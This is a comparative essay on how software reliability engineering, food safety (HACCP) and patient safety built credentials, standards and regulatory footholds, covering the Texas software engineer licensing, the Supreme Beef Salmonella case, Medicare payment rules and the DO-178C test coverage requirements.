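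The field also tried to settle on its methods. By 1994 researchers had developed more than a hundred reliability models, and an engineer had to choose one before estimating a program's reliability. A recommended practice that the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) published in 1993 narrowed the choice to four. Schneidewind had developed one of them, and Musa and Kazuhira Okumoto another. In 1996 Michael Lyu, a former Bell Labs engineer, edited a handbook that combined the theory with case studies from companies such as AT&T and IBM. Engineers then revised the AIAA document in a joint project with IEEE, which published it as standard 1633 in 2008.

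Researchers kept producing models anyway, and Lyu wrote in 2007 that there were hundreds, with more still appearing. Musa complained to Cusick in 2006 that researchers kept adjusting established models for small gains instead of breaking new ground or helping engineers apply existing ones. But Allen Nikora, a reliability specialist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, had seen the number of models as a sign of a dynamic field in the 1998 review he wrote with Bill Everett and Samuel Keene.

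Some evidence supports Nikora's view, since old models can fail on new kinds of software. In 2013, Luiz Capretz and colleagues tried three common models on two iPhone applications, one of them Skype. None fitted the data satisfactorily, because the failures came in bursts. Musa was also hardly neutral, since his own models were among the established ones.

Even so, Musa's complaint seems closer to the field's real difficulty. Few organisations measured reliability at all, and a company that kept no record of its software's failures could not benefit from a slightly better model.

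Academic incentives probably explain much of the surplus. A researcher can change a formula, fit it to old failure data and publish the result fairly quickly. Persuading a company to collect new data can take years and may produce nothing publishable. Cusick complains of a 2018 paper that combined reliability models with a 1976 measure of program complexity, which he thought others had fully covered years earlier.

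AOAC has far more methods than the software field had models in 1994, but this need not be a problem, because the methods cover many different substances and AOAC tested them in several laboratories before making them official. The AIAA also tried to separate the recommended models from the rest. However, AOAC's members worked in government laboratories and could use the approved methods to enforce the law, while the AIAA's engineers could only recommend models to companies, many of which did not want to measure anything.

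### Whether journals came before influence

The dates suggest that specialist journals did little to create the first demand for a field's work.

| Field | Early demand from outsiders | Society or foundation | Specialist journal or symposium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk and food inspection | City and state milk laws, before 1911 | 1911 | 1937 |
| Patient safety | Malpractice insurers in the 1980s, governments from about 2000 | 1985 and 1997 | 2002 (change of title) and 2005 |
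| Software reliability | Military, space and telephone projects, 1970s and 1980s | None of its own | 1990 |

Milk inspectors had legal powers long before they had a journal, and patient safety got its specialist journals after *To Err is Human* had made the subject famous. But the Harvard study and Leape's article on error had already appeared in the 1990s in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, where doctors with no particular interest in safety could come across them. A specialist journal might have accepted such papers more readily, but fewer of the people who needed persuading would have read them.

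Software reliability engineers also found their first users before they had a symposium, and they published in engineering journals from the 1970s. Their readers were mostly other engineers, who could use the models on their own projects but seldom had the power to require others to use them. The symposium and handbook made the methods easier to learn and may have helped the field survive, but they didn't give most software companies a reason to measure reliability. The researchers who kept refining the models had little incentive to look for such a reason.

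## Deciding who is qualified: licences, required training and voluntary certificates

Credentials are meant to establish who is competent to use a handbook or an official method. They differ most in what happens to someone who lacks one. Where a licence is required, as in medicine, that person may not do the work. A training requirement applies to the firm instead. A cannery, for example, may hire anyone to run its cookers, but it may not operate them without a trained supervisor. A voluntary certificate is not required for the work and only shows employers that the holder has met the issuer's standard.

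American food regulators relied mainly on required training. Patient safety specialists created a voluntary certificate. Texas tried to license software engineers, only a small share of whom were reliability specialists.

### Required training in food plants

Canning supervisors have had to take a course since the 1970s. Under the federal rule for low-acid canned food, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 113.10*, retort operators and can-seal inspectors must work under a supervisor trained at a school approved by the head of the FDA. The school must confirm that the supervisor completed the course satisfactorily, and the supervisor may oversee only the kinds of work it covered. Retort operators themselves need no certificate. A similar clause covers acidified foods such as pickles and gives credit for canning courses taken before 16 March 1979, as FindLaw shows.

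The FDA lets individuals, universities and technical institutes apply to run the course. According to the Consumer Brands Association's *FDA Recognition Process* (2025), their instructors should have several years' experience manufacturing both low-acid and acidified foods, and they must teach from FDA-approved materials.

The seafood rule of the 1990s is more flexible. It reserves certain tasks, including writing and revising the HACCP plan, for someone who has taken a recognised course or learned as much on the job. According to the Minnesota Department of Agriculture, a trained person must also repeat the hazard analysis at least once a year, even for a product that needs no plan. The department adds that this person does not have to be an employee, so a small fish smoker can hire a consultant for a few days. This makes the rule affordable, but the only person who fully understands the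 plan may be absent when a problem occurs, such as a refrigeration failure.

An alliance of universities, regulators and companies designed the standard seafood course. The Association of Food and Drug Officials issues the certificates, and its training protocol (AFDO, 2025) describes a complete system of courses, teaching materials, qualified trainers and courses to train the trainers. A would-be trainer needs a background in food science or a related field, experience with seafood HACCP, and a basic certificate from 2011 or later. For everyone else, certificates never expire, according to AFDO's *Seafood HACCP Alliance FAQ's*, so a plant can still rely on someone who took the course in the 1990s.

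By 2016 the course had trained 45,000 people, according to Sea Grant (2016), the university network that provided much of the teaching. The United States had 3,137 seafood processing and wholesale plants, or one for about every 14 people trained. The average number of trained people working at each plant is lower, because the total includes government inspectors and people trained abroad, and some others must have left the industry.

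From 2015, the role of "preventive controls qualified individual" extended the same idea to most other food factories. The rule, quoted in Food Engineering, requires training in "the development and application of risk-based preventive controls" or, as with seafood, equivalent job experience. On produce farms, at least one supervisor or other responsible person must have had recognised or equivalent training, and the clause in the eCFR does not offer job experience as an alternative.

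The recognised course for factories takes two and a half to three days. Food Safety Magazine advertised it in 2026 at an early-bird price of $1,675, while a public college in North Carolina charged $350 for an online version in December 2024 (NCBioNetwork's *FSPCA Preventive Controls For Human Foods v1.2*). The FDA paid for the first version of the curriculum and sent its own food safety staff on the course alongside people from industry, so inspectors and factories learned the same interpretation of the rule.

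Between 2016 and October 2023, the course produced more than 148,000 certificates and nearly 2,300 lead instructors, according to *FSPCA Preventive Controls Updated Curriculum Highlights* by Bucknavage and Gombas (2023), who both help to run the programme. That is roughly 64 certificates per instructor, so training the instructors first seems to have let the course grow so quickly.

These totals count people who completed a three-day course, which is not enough to make someone good at hazard analysis. Bucknavage and Gombas admit that participants struggled to decide when part of an ordinary programme, such as sanitation, should become a formal preventive control. This gap is serious because Stier and Sperber blamed poor cleaning and sanitation for most failures in plants with HACCP. FDA inspectors can partly make up for it by judging the plan itself, whatever certificate its author holds.

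### The patient safety certificate

Nobody needs a certificate to work in patient safety. The main certificate, the Certified Professional in Patient Safety (CPPS), dates from 2012 and now belongs to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), the charity that absorbed the National Patient Safety Foundation.

Candidates for the examination need either a bachelor's degree and three years' experience in or around health care, or a two-year associate degree and five years' experience. Patient safety must be integral to their present or future job. The certification board checks a limited number of applications at random. The examination covers safety culture, system design, responses to risk and performance measurement, according to IHI's *Certified Professional in Patient Safety (CPPS)*. Holders renew the certificate every three years through continuing education, without another examination,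 according to My Next Move's *Certified Professional in Patient Safety (CPPS)*.

The number of certificate holders grew slowly at first. The Certification Board for Professionals in Patient Safety announced the thousandth in October 2015, more than three years after the launch (*1,000 Strong*, 2015). IHI reported 5,000 in 2022, and by autumn 2026 more than 8,000 people had earned the certificate. Some of them will have retired or let it lapse. Even if all 8,000 were still active and worked in American hospitals, there would be little more than one for each of the roughly 6,000 hospitals.

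The evidence that certificate holders make care safer is thin. IHI reports that 79% of holders said the certificate had helped them improve care where they worked, and that 81% had led initiatives across a whole organisation or health system since earning it. But people who choose to take a patient safety examination would probably have led such initiatives anyway. Both figures should be treated with the caution IHI shows elsewhere on the same page, where it declines to compare the pass rates of candidates who did and did not take its $449 review course, because the candidates chose whether to take it.

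A better test would compare harm in hospitals that hired certificate holders with harm in similar hospitals that did not. It would have to use a type of harm that is easy to count, such as central-line infections, because reviewers disagree so much about adverse events. Hospitals already committed to safety probably hire more certificate holders, so researchers would also have to account for that.

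### Texas licenses software engineers

Texas has restricted the title "engineer" since 1937. By the 1990s, thousands of programmers had "software engineer" on their business cards, and companies such as Microsoft were certifying people as "system engineers". In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers responded by recognising software engineering as a branch of engineering in which people could get a licence.

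No examination existed for software engineering, so the board used an existing rule that let very experienced engineers skip the usual tests. An applicant needed a suitable degree, 16 years of engineering experience (12 with an accredited engineering degree) and references from nine people, five of them licensed engineers. John Speed, the board's former executive director, explained the rules in *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* (1999), an article for practitioners.

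Few people needed the licence to do their work. Like most states, Texas exempted engineers who worked only for their full-time employer, on its own facilities or products, provided they did not call themselves engineers outside the company. Speed advised them to practise "title abstinence". The exemption covered most people who wrote safety-critical software, since companies rather than freelancers made nearly all of it. The manufacturer of a radiation machine like the Therac-25 could have employed only unlicensed programmers.

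It was also unclear which software work legally counted as engineering. Speed thought that software for finance or business generally did not. But Donald Bagert, who sat on the board's advisory committee, recalled in *Texas Licensing of Software Engineers* (2002) that the board's working definition listed "information or financial systems" among its examples.

In 1999 a Texas legislator introduced a bill to suspend the new licences until an advisory committee's recommendations were in place. It would also have let holders of company certificates use the word "engineer" if they added an equally prominent disclaimer. The bill died in committee. Opponents of licensing had warned that companies would leave Texas, but Bagert knew of no evidence that any had. By May 2002 the state had only 44 licensed software engineers, at employers including IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments. Bagert had met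 about three quarters of them and thought well of them, so the board seems to have chosen good people.

### The computing association objects

Much of the argument was about jurisdiction, in Abbott's sense. In *Taking the Lead in Licensing Software Engineers* (1999), Bagert warned that electrical engineers might have written most of the rules if computing people had not taken part. That had already happened in computer engineering, whose graduates took electrical engineering examinations in most states. He expected licensing to spread to most of the country and urged the computing community to lead it.

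At first the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists and programmers, agreed to help write the examinations. In May 1999 its governing council voted against licensing as premature. *Not Now, Not Like This* (2000), which explains the vote, reports that the Texas board told the association's panel it wanted to license software engineers to assure public safety. The panel concluded that no test could do this, because programmers had nothing like a building code and hardly even a vocabulary for discussing whether a program was structurally sound. Some panel members thought that licensing would help the field mature, but the council decided that the likely harm outweighed this benefit. In June 2000 the ACM also left its joint committee with IEEE's computer society.

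Assuring public safety is too strict a test for licensing, since even a medical licence does not guarantee that a doctor will never injure anyone. The association's better argument was that the field lacked settled knowledge. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who chaired its task force on safety-critical software, expanded on this in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002). They found no generally agreed body of knowledge for building such software, and little scientific evaluation of the techniques in use. An IEEE committee was compiling what every software engineer should know, but it had explicitly left out the special knowledge that safety-critical systems require.

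An instructor on the cannery supervisor's course can teach that the coldest part of the can needs the equivalent of 2.5 minutes at 121°C, and an examiner can mark any other answer wrong. Nobody could write a comparable question about how to make flight software safe. When experts disagree, whoever writes the exam decides which view candidates must follow to pass. In *Software Engineering's "Body of Knowledge"*, Cem Kaner, a lawyer and software testing expert on the task force, argued that the IEEE committee's document favoured rigid, paper-heavy practices that developers had declined to adopt voluntarily, and that a licence based on it would spread them anyway.

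Knight and Leveson had practical objections too. The general examination for new engineers covered chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which few programmers study. The examiners used only multiple-choice questions, because they feared legal challenges to subjective marking, and took about three years to update a test. Licences also carried only the title "Professional Engineer", so each holder had to judge their own competence in software.

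American courts had refused to let people sue programmers for malpractice, partly because programming was not a licensed profession. Licences would change that, and Knight and Leveson also worried that juries and insurers might then define good practice. This is a risk in a field without agreed standards, but insurers can also help. The Harvard anaesthetists wrote their monitoring standards because their malpractice insurer asked whether accidents were preventable.

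### An examination with 81 candidates

The national examination was first offered in 2013. The Texas board, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), IEEE's computer society and IEEE-USA had developed it, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). Candidates could now qualify with far less experience than the Texas waiver required.

The examination attracted only 81 candidates over its first five sittings, or about 16 each. NCEES, the council that runs the national engineering examinations, reviews any test with fewer than 50 first-time candidates across two consecutive sittings, and this one was well below that threshold. In February 2018 the council decided to drop the examination. Only 19 people registered for the April 2018 sitting, and the council held the last one in April 2019.

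Aaron Collins, an engineering dean who serves on IEEE-USA's licensing committee, attributed the low numbers partly to the general examination that candidates had to pass first. Collins said that many competent software engineers were unprepared for it, and that those who were prepared could take the computer engineering examination instead. The general examination must have put some people off, but it does not explain why engineers with the right training also skip licensing. Knight and Leveson reported that about 40% of civil engineers were licensed in 2001, against 10% of electrical engineers, who study for the same general examination. More civil engineers are licensed because state agencies will not approve the designs for many buildings and roads until a licensed engineer has signed them. No agency asked for such a signature on software.

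A protected title proved to be a weak substitute for such a requirement. In the Canadian province of Alberta, the engineering regulator, APEGA, went to court to stop companies from calling unlicensed employees software engineers. The judge refused, finding that the employees were not practising engineering, according to Mondaq's *Software Engineer an Industry Norm or a Professional Designation*. In 2023 the provincial government removed protection for the title. Engineers Canada's *Canada's engineering regulators united in opposition to Alberta's Bill 7* (2023) objected that the law disregarded the expertise and ethical commitment expected of engineers. But APEGA's *Notification of Changes to the Engineering and Geoscience Professions Act* (2023) told members that anyone practising engineering in the technology industry still needed a licence, so the change mainly affected who could use the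 title.

### Choosing between them

Only a licence lets an outside body remove an incompetent person from the work. It can also exclude competent people, such as the many good programmers who had no engineering degree. In a field short of workers, examiners will be under pressure to set the pass mark low. Knight and Leveson expected a test of minimal competence to do little for safety. A licence makes most sense where one person's judgement can do great harm and examiners agree on what that person should know.

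Required training excludes hardly anyone, because most people in the industry can complete a three-day course. The standard is low, but it applies to every firm covered by the rule, including those that would never have volunteered. A voluntary certificate can set a higher standard, since nobody loses a job by failing, but it mostly attracts people who already care about the subject.

The lighter credentials can change faster than licences, but not by much. The food safety course took nearly two years to revise, compared with three years for an engineering examination. Food trainers could tolerate the delay because the science changes slowly, whereas employers in the 1990s were advertising for programming skills that would be out of date within a few years. A voluntary certificate is quicker to introduce, because a group of experts can offer one without waiting for a legislature. That may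 also be a reason to distrust it, since they can offer it before there is much settled knowledge to test.

Licences, required training and voluntary certificates can all create false confidence. The ACM council feared that its support for licensing would make people think somebody knew how to make software safe. A hospital might likewise cite its certified safety officer as evidence that it is safe, and a food factory might cite a training certificate. Food regulators have the best protection against this because they inspect the food safety plan and the factory as well as the person's training.

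| Credential | What happens without it | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Seafood HACCP training | The firm must find someone trained or equally experienced | 45,000 trained by 2016 |
| Preventive controls course | The same | More than 148,000 certificates by October 2023 |
| Certified Professional in Patient Safety | Nothing, unless an employer asks for it | More than 8,000 by autumn 2026 |
| US software engineering examination | Nothing for most software engineers, who were exempt from licensing | 81 candidates in the first five sittings |

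A voluntary credential has failed if few people bother to earn it. British software engineers could become chartered engineers from about 1990, but few did. In a note published alongside Speed's article, the consultant Trevor Burridge described why: employers did not ask for the qualification because few applicants had it, and applicants did not pursue it because employers did not ask. A legal requirement breaks this circle by making employers look for qualified people whether or not they see the point. The patient safety examination is also voluntary, so certificate holders have had to persuade employers, one at a time, to look for the qualification. They have had more success than the software engineers, but hospitals can still appoint people without the certificate.

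## Writing the discipline into regulation, accreditation and payment

Hospitals can ignore a patient safety certificate much more easily than the payment terms of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans. Such rules can require an organisation to follow a method, achieve a result or put a particular kind of person in charge. Food regulators mostly required a method, while American health officials have tried all three approaches with hospitals. Aviation authorities considered requiring a measured result from software, but decided that nobody could measure it well enough and required a method instead.

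Rules about method differ in how much they let the firm decide. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) distinguish technology-based rules, which prescribe particular equipment or steps, from management-based rules, which require each firm to study its own hazards and write a plan, and usually to follow it. HACCP is one of their main examples of management-based regulation. Performance-based rules instead set a result and let the firm choose how to achieve it.

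They expect a performance rule to work when government can measure the result cheaply, and a technology rule to work when firms are similar and change slowly. Food factories often meet neither condition. Inspectors cannot see bacteria, laboratory results may arrive after perishable food has left the plant, and the FDA once said that no two juice makers used the same materials, technique or premises. That leaves a management-based rule as the main option, though it may still work badly.

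### Food companies write the plan

The first HACCP rule, issued in 1973, covered low-acid canned food and followed a petition from the canners themselves. Canners had to register their plants with the FDA and file the cooking process for each product and can size. The agency could bar a canner that did not comply from shipping food without an emergency permit. Careful canners had good reason to want the rule, since a competitor's botulism case could ruin their sales too.

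Later rules extended HACCP to seafood in 1995, meat and poultry in 1996 and juice in 2001. Under the seafood rule, if a processor needs a HACCP plan and does not have one, its fish counts as adulterated even if every piece is clean, so the FDA can act without finding contaminated fish. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) has a stronger power over meat, which companies cannot sell without its mark of inspection. If the department withdraws its inspectors, the plant has to stop operating.

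Congress extended the approach to most other food factories in the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011. The act does not mention HACCP by name, but Jenny Scott, a senior adviser at the FDA, described it to NASA as "HACCP on steroids". The last businesses came under the requirements in 2018. Importers also have to verify that their foreign suppliers comply, so the act reaches factories that American inspectors seldom visit. The act also gave the FDA power to order recalls and to suspend a factory's registration, without which it cannot sell food in the United States.

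The rules under the act cover allergens, sanitation and ingredients from suppliers, as well as the critical control points of a classic HACCP plan. But Stier (2017) points out in *How the history of food safety shapes today's rules* that companies must validate only their process controls, such as cooking, by showing that they control the hazard. Sanitation and allergen controls are exempt from validation, which is awkward because Stier and Sperber had blamed many failures on poor sanitation.

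Buyers as well as regulators pushed food companies to adopt HACCP. Stier attributes much of its growth in America to large processors, grocery chains and restaurant companies, which told suppliers they would not buy from anyone without a food safety plan. A very small company may need a plan to keep its customers even if it is exempt from the federal rules. These buyers often rely on private auditors, whom the supplier usually pays. Coglianese and Lazer warn that such auditors have an incentive to be lenient. In 2008 one auditor gave a "superior" rating to a Georgia plant of the Peanut Corporation of America, whose peanut products then made more than 700 people ill.

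### How scientists made HACCP an international standard

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, run by two United Nations agencies, adopted guidelines on HACCP in 1993. It soon sent them back to its hygiene committee for improvement, and a US-led working group prepared a new draft. According to Stier, the 1997 version brought Codex and the American advisory committee into agreement on the seven principles and five preliminary steps.

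Codex cannot order governments to adopt its texts. But under a World Trade Organization agreement in force since 1995, a country whose food rules conform to Codex standards has a strong defence if another country challenges those rules as a barrier to trade. A country with stricter rules may have to justify them scientifically. The agreement thus gave some legal force to a voluntary text written largely by scientists, although it creates no duty for individual factories.

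The scientists involved were a fairly small circle, and some belonged to an international commission of food microbiologists that published a book on HACCP in 1988. The circle had roots in an older campaign for hygiene. *The Emergence of International Safety Standards and Guidelines*, a history of this work, quotes the bacteriologist Betty Hobbs, who in 1953 warned people not to lick their fingers before picking up food wrapping paper.

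In *Standardising through concepts*, the sociologist David Demortain (2007) argues that these experts spread HACCP by turning the practices of particular companies into a universal concept, then developing tools that helped users turn the concept back into practice. The decision tree in the Codex guidelines is an example. It uses a series of questions to establish whether each step in production is a critical control point. A dairy and a fish cannery can use the same tree and produce different plans.

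Demortain also finds that experts dominated the writing of the general rules, while governments asserted their power by developing their own tools for applying them. Governments sometimes let users depart from the experts' concept where it caused problems. This helps explain why countries that agreed on the principles could enforce them differently. Canada, for instance, required fish processors to get their plans approved in advance, while the FDA looked at American processors' plans only when it inspected their plants.

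Expert agreement may not be enough for every standard. *The Many Meanings of 'Standard'* (Demortain, 2010), a later study of the Codex standard for food risk analysis, argues that even a ready-made model backed by international experts could not become a standard until someone had bridged regulators' different understandings of it. HACCP had an advantage because regulators could watch it working in a cannery before they debated the wording.

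### What an inspector can check

Inspectors have a harder job when a rule lets each company write its own plan than when it prescribes a thermometer. They have to judge whether the company identified the right hazards and whether it follows the plan when no inspector is there. HACCP records help with this. Scott told NASA that before HACCP, inspectors saw only a snapshot of the plant on the day they came.

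Even so, the early results were poor. Coglianese and Lazer report that the FDA could visit fish processors only once a year and looked at a single product line on each visit. In about half of the visits that line was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the seafood rule took effect, most processors' plans still did not comply with it.

Although the USDA had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant, it found significant violations of the HACCP rule in 44 of the 47 plants it examined in depth in 2000 and 2001. In 42 of these, the company had not completed its hazard analysis. The 47 were under 1% of all plants, and the rest may have been better if the department picked ones it was already worried about. But the inspectors stationed in the plants had learned to check carcasses by sight and smell, and many could not judge whether a company's plan was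 any good, only whether the company followed it. Officials at the two largest inspection offices said reviewing all the plans in their areas might take up to five more years.

A company may also know about a hazard that an inspector would never find, and leave it out of the plan because controlling it would be expensive. Coglianese and Lazer see this as a basic difficulty. The state uses a management-based rule because companies know their own plants best, but that also makes it hard to tell when they are hiding something. Approving plans in advance, as Canada did, brings regulators in earlier but takes more staff. Either way, the state must employ people who understand hazard analysis, so such a rule creates work for a discipline's experts in government as well as in industry.

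### Supreme Beef and the limits of mandating a result

In 1996 the USDA added limits on *Salmonella* contamination to its HACCP rule for meat. It would test finished products, and no more than 7.5% of a plant's ground beef should be contaminated, the department's estimate of the national rate. The department tested ground beef in series of 53 samples, and a plant passed if no more than 5 were positive. After three failed series in a row, the department would suspend inspection.

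The allowance for bad luck was generous. A plant with a true rate of exactly 7.5% would pass each series about 80% of the time, so its chance of failing three independent series in a row was about 0.8%.

Supreme Beef, a Texas company that ground meat from other suppliers, failed the first series with 47% of samples positive and the second with 20.8%. It objected that its own parallel tests had found only 7.5%. It failed again in the autumn of 1999 and promised to comply within 180 days, but did not explain how. The company sued on the day the department planned to withdraw its inspectors.

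In *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2001), a federal appeals court sided with the company in an opinion by Judge Patrick Higginbotham. The law let the department act against meat prepared in insanitary conditions that might have "rendered" it injurious to health. The court took "rendered" to mean something in the plant must have made the meat worse. Supreme Beef said the bacteria had arrived in the beef trimmings it bought, and the department did not dispute this. The department tested only the finished meat, so it could not tell what had happened in the plant.

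Testing the meat on arrival as well would not have made the standard lawful. Ordinary cooking kills *Salmonella*, so the law did not treat its presence in raw meat as making the meat injurious to health. The court therefore held that even the spread of *Salmonella* from one batch to another was not enough to justify the standard. Another court had earlier upheld an FDA rule requiring smoked fish to be heated to control botulism. The judges distinguished that case because the FDA rule prescribed a step inside the plant, whereas the beef standard in effect regulated what the company bought.

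The department kept testing. According to Food Engineering's *USDA to continue testing for Salmonella*, two failed series of tests would now lead to an in-depth review of the plant's food safety system. The department could no longer close a plant for failed tests alone. Senator Tom Harkin proposed a law to restore that power, but the meat industry's trade association opposed it. In a statement quoted by Frontline, a television documentary series, the association's J. Patrick Boyle said that Congress had already rejected the idea twice.

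The argument over legal authority returned in 2024, when the USDA proposed banning the sale of raw poultry with certain levels and types of *Salmonella*. The department received 7,089 comments and withdrew the proposal in April 2025. According to the Federal Register, the department's authority to set such limits was among the most disputed points. In June 2026 it announced a voluntary pilot. *USDA launches Salmonella pilot project for raw poultry plants* (The Poultry Site, 2026) reports that participating plants can measure *Salmonella* at successive stages of production or add a proven control point to their HACCP plans. They can also ask to test carcasses less often.

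A contamination limit also depends on a test that everyone trusts. Beach (2026) reports in *Consumer Reports wants USDA to release information about Salmonella testing* that the USDA had come to consider some previously approved methods unsatisfactory because they gave false positives. A company facing closure would raise those false positives in court.

### Accrediting hospitals

Most American hospitals took on patient safety obligations through a private non-profit organisation, the Joint Commission. It sends surveyors to hospitals without warning, usually about every three years. Since Medicare began in the 1960s, the government has generally accepted the commission's accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets the federal conditions for payment. The commission's accreditation is legally voluntary, but a hospital that gives it up must satisfy state inspectors or another approved accreditor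 to receive Medicare payments.

The commission introduced its National Patient Safety Goals in 2003. They turned lessons from the new field into specific duties. For example, staff must identify a patient in two ways, such as by name and date of birth, before giving a drug. If surveyors find a failure, the hospital normally has to correct it and show that it has done so. Hospitals rarely lose accreditation altogether. That penalty is hard to use because closing a town's only hospital could harm more patients than the fault did.

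On 1 January 2026 the commission replaced these goals with 14 National Performance Goals. According to McDermott's *Joint Commission announces key accreditation updates for 2026*, some elements of the new goals go beyond Medicare's conditions, although many come directly from them. The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) requires hospitals to evaluate how promptly staff report critical test results, and to measure and set goals for patient flow, including the supply of beds. Each hospital sets its own patient-flow goals, as a food company sets the limits in its HACCP plan.

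Another goal requires hospitals to designate a nurse executive who is a registered nurse. Dinsmore's *Joint Commission Mandates Nurse Staffing as National Performance Goal for 2026* presents this goal as the first national standard for nurse staffing. But OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025) reports that the new chapter introduced no new requirements. The commission probably gathered existing requirements from elsewhere in its manual and made them more prominent, a change that lawyers can reasonably report as news.

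Patient safety specialists have therefore lost a chapter name but kept most of the chapter's content. From January 2027, the commission will also adopt a standard list of serious reportable events across all the organisations it accredits, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 Joint Commission moves in January*. The list includes events such as surgery on the wrong part of the body.

### Protecting reports from lawsuits

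Unlike the other measures, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 makes reporting voluntary. *To Err is Human* had argued that doctors and nurses would hide their mistakes as long as lawyers could use their reports in court. Under the act, a hospital can send reports to a "patient safety organisation", which collects them from many hospitals and looks for patterns. Lawyers generally cannot obtain these reports or use them in a malpractice suit, and anyone who improperly discloses them risks a fine.

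The protection does not cover the patient's ordinary medical record, so an injured patient can still find out what treatment the hospital gave. It also does not cover reports that a hospital keeps for another purpose. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Florida ruled that hospitals could not use the act to withhold incident reports required by state law. Hospital lawyers therefore have to consider why staff wrote each document, which may discourage reporting a little.

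The act gave patient safety specialists a legally recognised place to do their work, but they still had to persuade hospitals to send reports.

### Medicare refuses to pay

On 1 October 2008 Medicare stopped paying hospitals extra for ten categories of harm that patients suffered in their care. The categories included objects left inside patients after surgery, transfusions of the wrong blood type, severe pressure sores and infections from central lines. Congress had ordered the change in 2005. The law required the chosen conditions to be costly or common, to lead to a higher payment, and to be reasonably preventable by following evidence-based guidelines. Through this last requirement, patient safety research helped determine what Medicare would pay for.

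Medicare pays a fixed amount for each admission, depending on the diagnosis, and pays more if the patient has a serious complication. Suppose, with invented figures, that it pays $10,000 for an operation and $14,000 if the patient also has an infection. Before the rule, the hospital received $14,000 even if the patient caught the infection there. Afterwards, it received $10,000 in that case, and $14,000 only if the patient had arrived with the infection.

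To apply the rule, Medicare needed hospitals to record which conditions patients had on admission, a baseline that the ground beef standard lacked. But hospitals make these records themselves, so they have an incentive to report that a pressure sore was already there.

The penalty was small. If the patient also had another serious complication that was not on the list, the hospital still got the higher payment. Officials expected to save about $20 million a year, a tiny amount for Medicare. But the rule made hospital finance departments take an interest in infections and falls, much as the cost of negligence claims had interested British managers around 1990.

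Medicare later added stronger incentives. From October 2014, the quarter of hospitals with the worst scores for certain harms lost 1% of their Medicare payments. Some hospitals are always in the worst quarter, so a hospital could improve and still lose money if others improved faster. A separate programme penalises hospitals whose patients return too often soon after discharge. *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reported in October 2026 that about 80% of hospitals were losing some pay under that programme, up from 78% the year before. Readmissions are a poor measure of injuries, since patients can also return because their illness got worse.

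Medicare has also asked hospitals how they manage safety. Under the Patient Safety Structural Measure, adopted in 2024, hospitals had to report whether they followed 25 practices in 2025, such as having leaders who gave safety priority and working with a patient safety organisation. A hospital that did not answer could lose a quarter of its annual payment increase. One that answered "no" to every question lost nothing, though Medicare planned to publish the scores. The measure made hospital leaders go through the discipline's main recommendations one by one, but the government relied on them to answer honestly.

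### What aviation demands of software

Software reliability engineers had a chance to get their models into regulation, but failed. In 1992 the industry body RTCA published DO-178B, a standard for developing aircraft software. American authorities accept it as one way to get such software certified, and in practice it is the usual way. Its drafters had hoped to set numerical limits for the probability of software errors, but after examining the available methods they concluded that nobody could have confidence in the results "at the level required for this purpose". A year later, Butler and Finelli published their calculation of how long the necessary tests would take.

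DO-178B allowed a company to propose a software reliability model as evidence if it justified its choice in its certification plan and the authorities agreed. DO-178C, which replaced the standard in 2011, no longer mentions this possibility. It offers no guidance on the models because "currently available methods do not provide results in which confidence can be placed". C. Michael Holloway, an engineer at NASA, compared the two passages in a mailing-list post, *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)* (2015), and thought one could reasonably conclude that acceptance of the models had fallen.

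The change is larger than it looks, because the earlier criticism applied only to the very high confidence that aircraft require, and the later passage has no such qualification. The later passage refers specifically to predictions based on development data, such as the rate at which testers find defects. That includes growth models but not long statistical tests of a finished program.

Aviation relies on process assurance instead. Engineers first assess what would happen if the software failed, then assign it a level from A (failure could be catastrophic) to E (failure would not affect safety). DO-178C sets 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D. The developer must write down the requirements, trace each one to the code and to tests, and explain any code that no requirement calls for. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must check much of the work.

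The standard also sets rules for how thoroughly tests must exercise the code. At level C they must run every statement. At level B they must also make every decision in the program come out both ways. Level A adds a requirement to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program applies a brake if the aircraft is on the ground and either the pilot has pulled a lever or an automatic system has asked for braking. Four tests are enough:

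| On the ground | Lever pulled | Automatic request | Brake applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The top two tests differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, so comparing them shows that this condition affects the outcome by itself. Comparing the top test with the third shows the same for the lever, and comparing the bottom two shows it for the automatic request. A decision with n conditions has 2^n combinations but usually needs only about n + 1 tests, which for ten conditions means about 11 tests instead of 1,024.

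An official can check all this from documents and test results. The certifying authority, or company engineers acting on its behalf, reviews the plans at the start and the evidence as the work proceeds. The aircraft cannot carry passengers without approval. But no step produces a failure rate, and the 737 MAX crashes showed that software can meet its requirements and still be unsafe.

### Method, result or person

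| Hook | What it requires | Who checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seafood HACCP rule, 1995 | Method: write and follow a plan | FDA inspectors | The fish counts as adulterated |
| Meat HACCP rule, 1996 | Method: write and follow a plan | USDA inspectors in the plant | The plant can lose inspection and have to stop |
| *Salmonella* standard for ground beef, 1996 | Result: at most 7.5% contaminated | USDA laboratories | Suspension after three failures, until the court ruled in 2001 |
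| Hospital accreditation goals | Mostly method, with some required posts | Joint Commission surveyors | Correction, and rarely loss of accreditation |
| Medicare's 2008 rule | Result: avoid the listed harms | Medicare, from the hospital's own records | No extra payment |
| DO-178C, 2011 | Method: meet the objectives for the software's level | Aviation authorities and their delegates | No certification |

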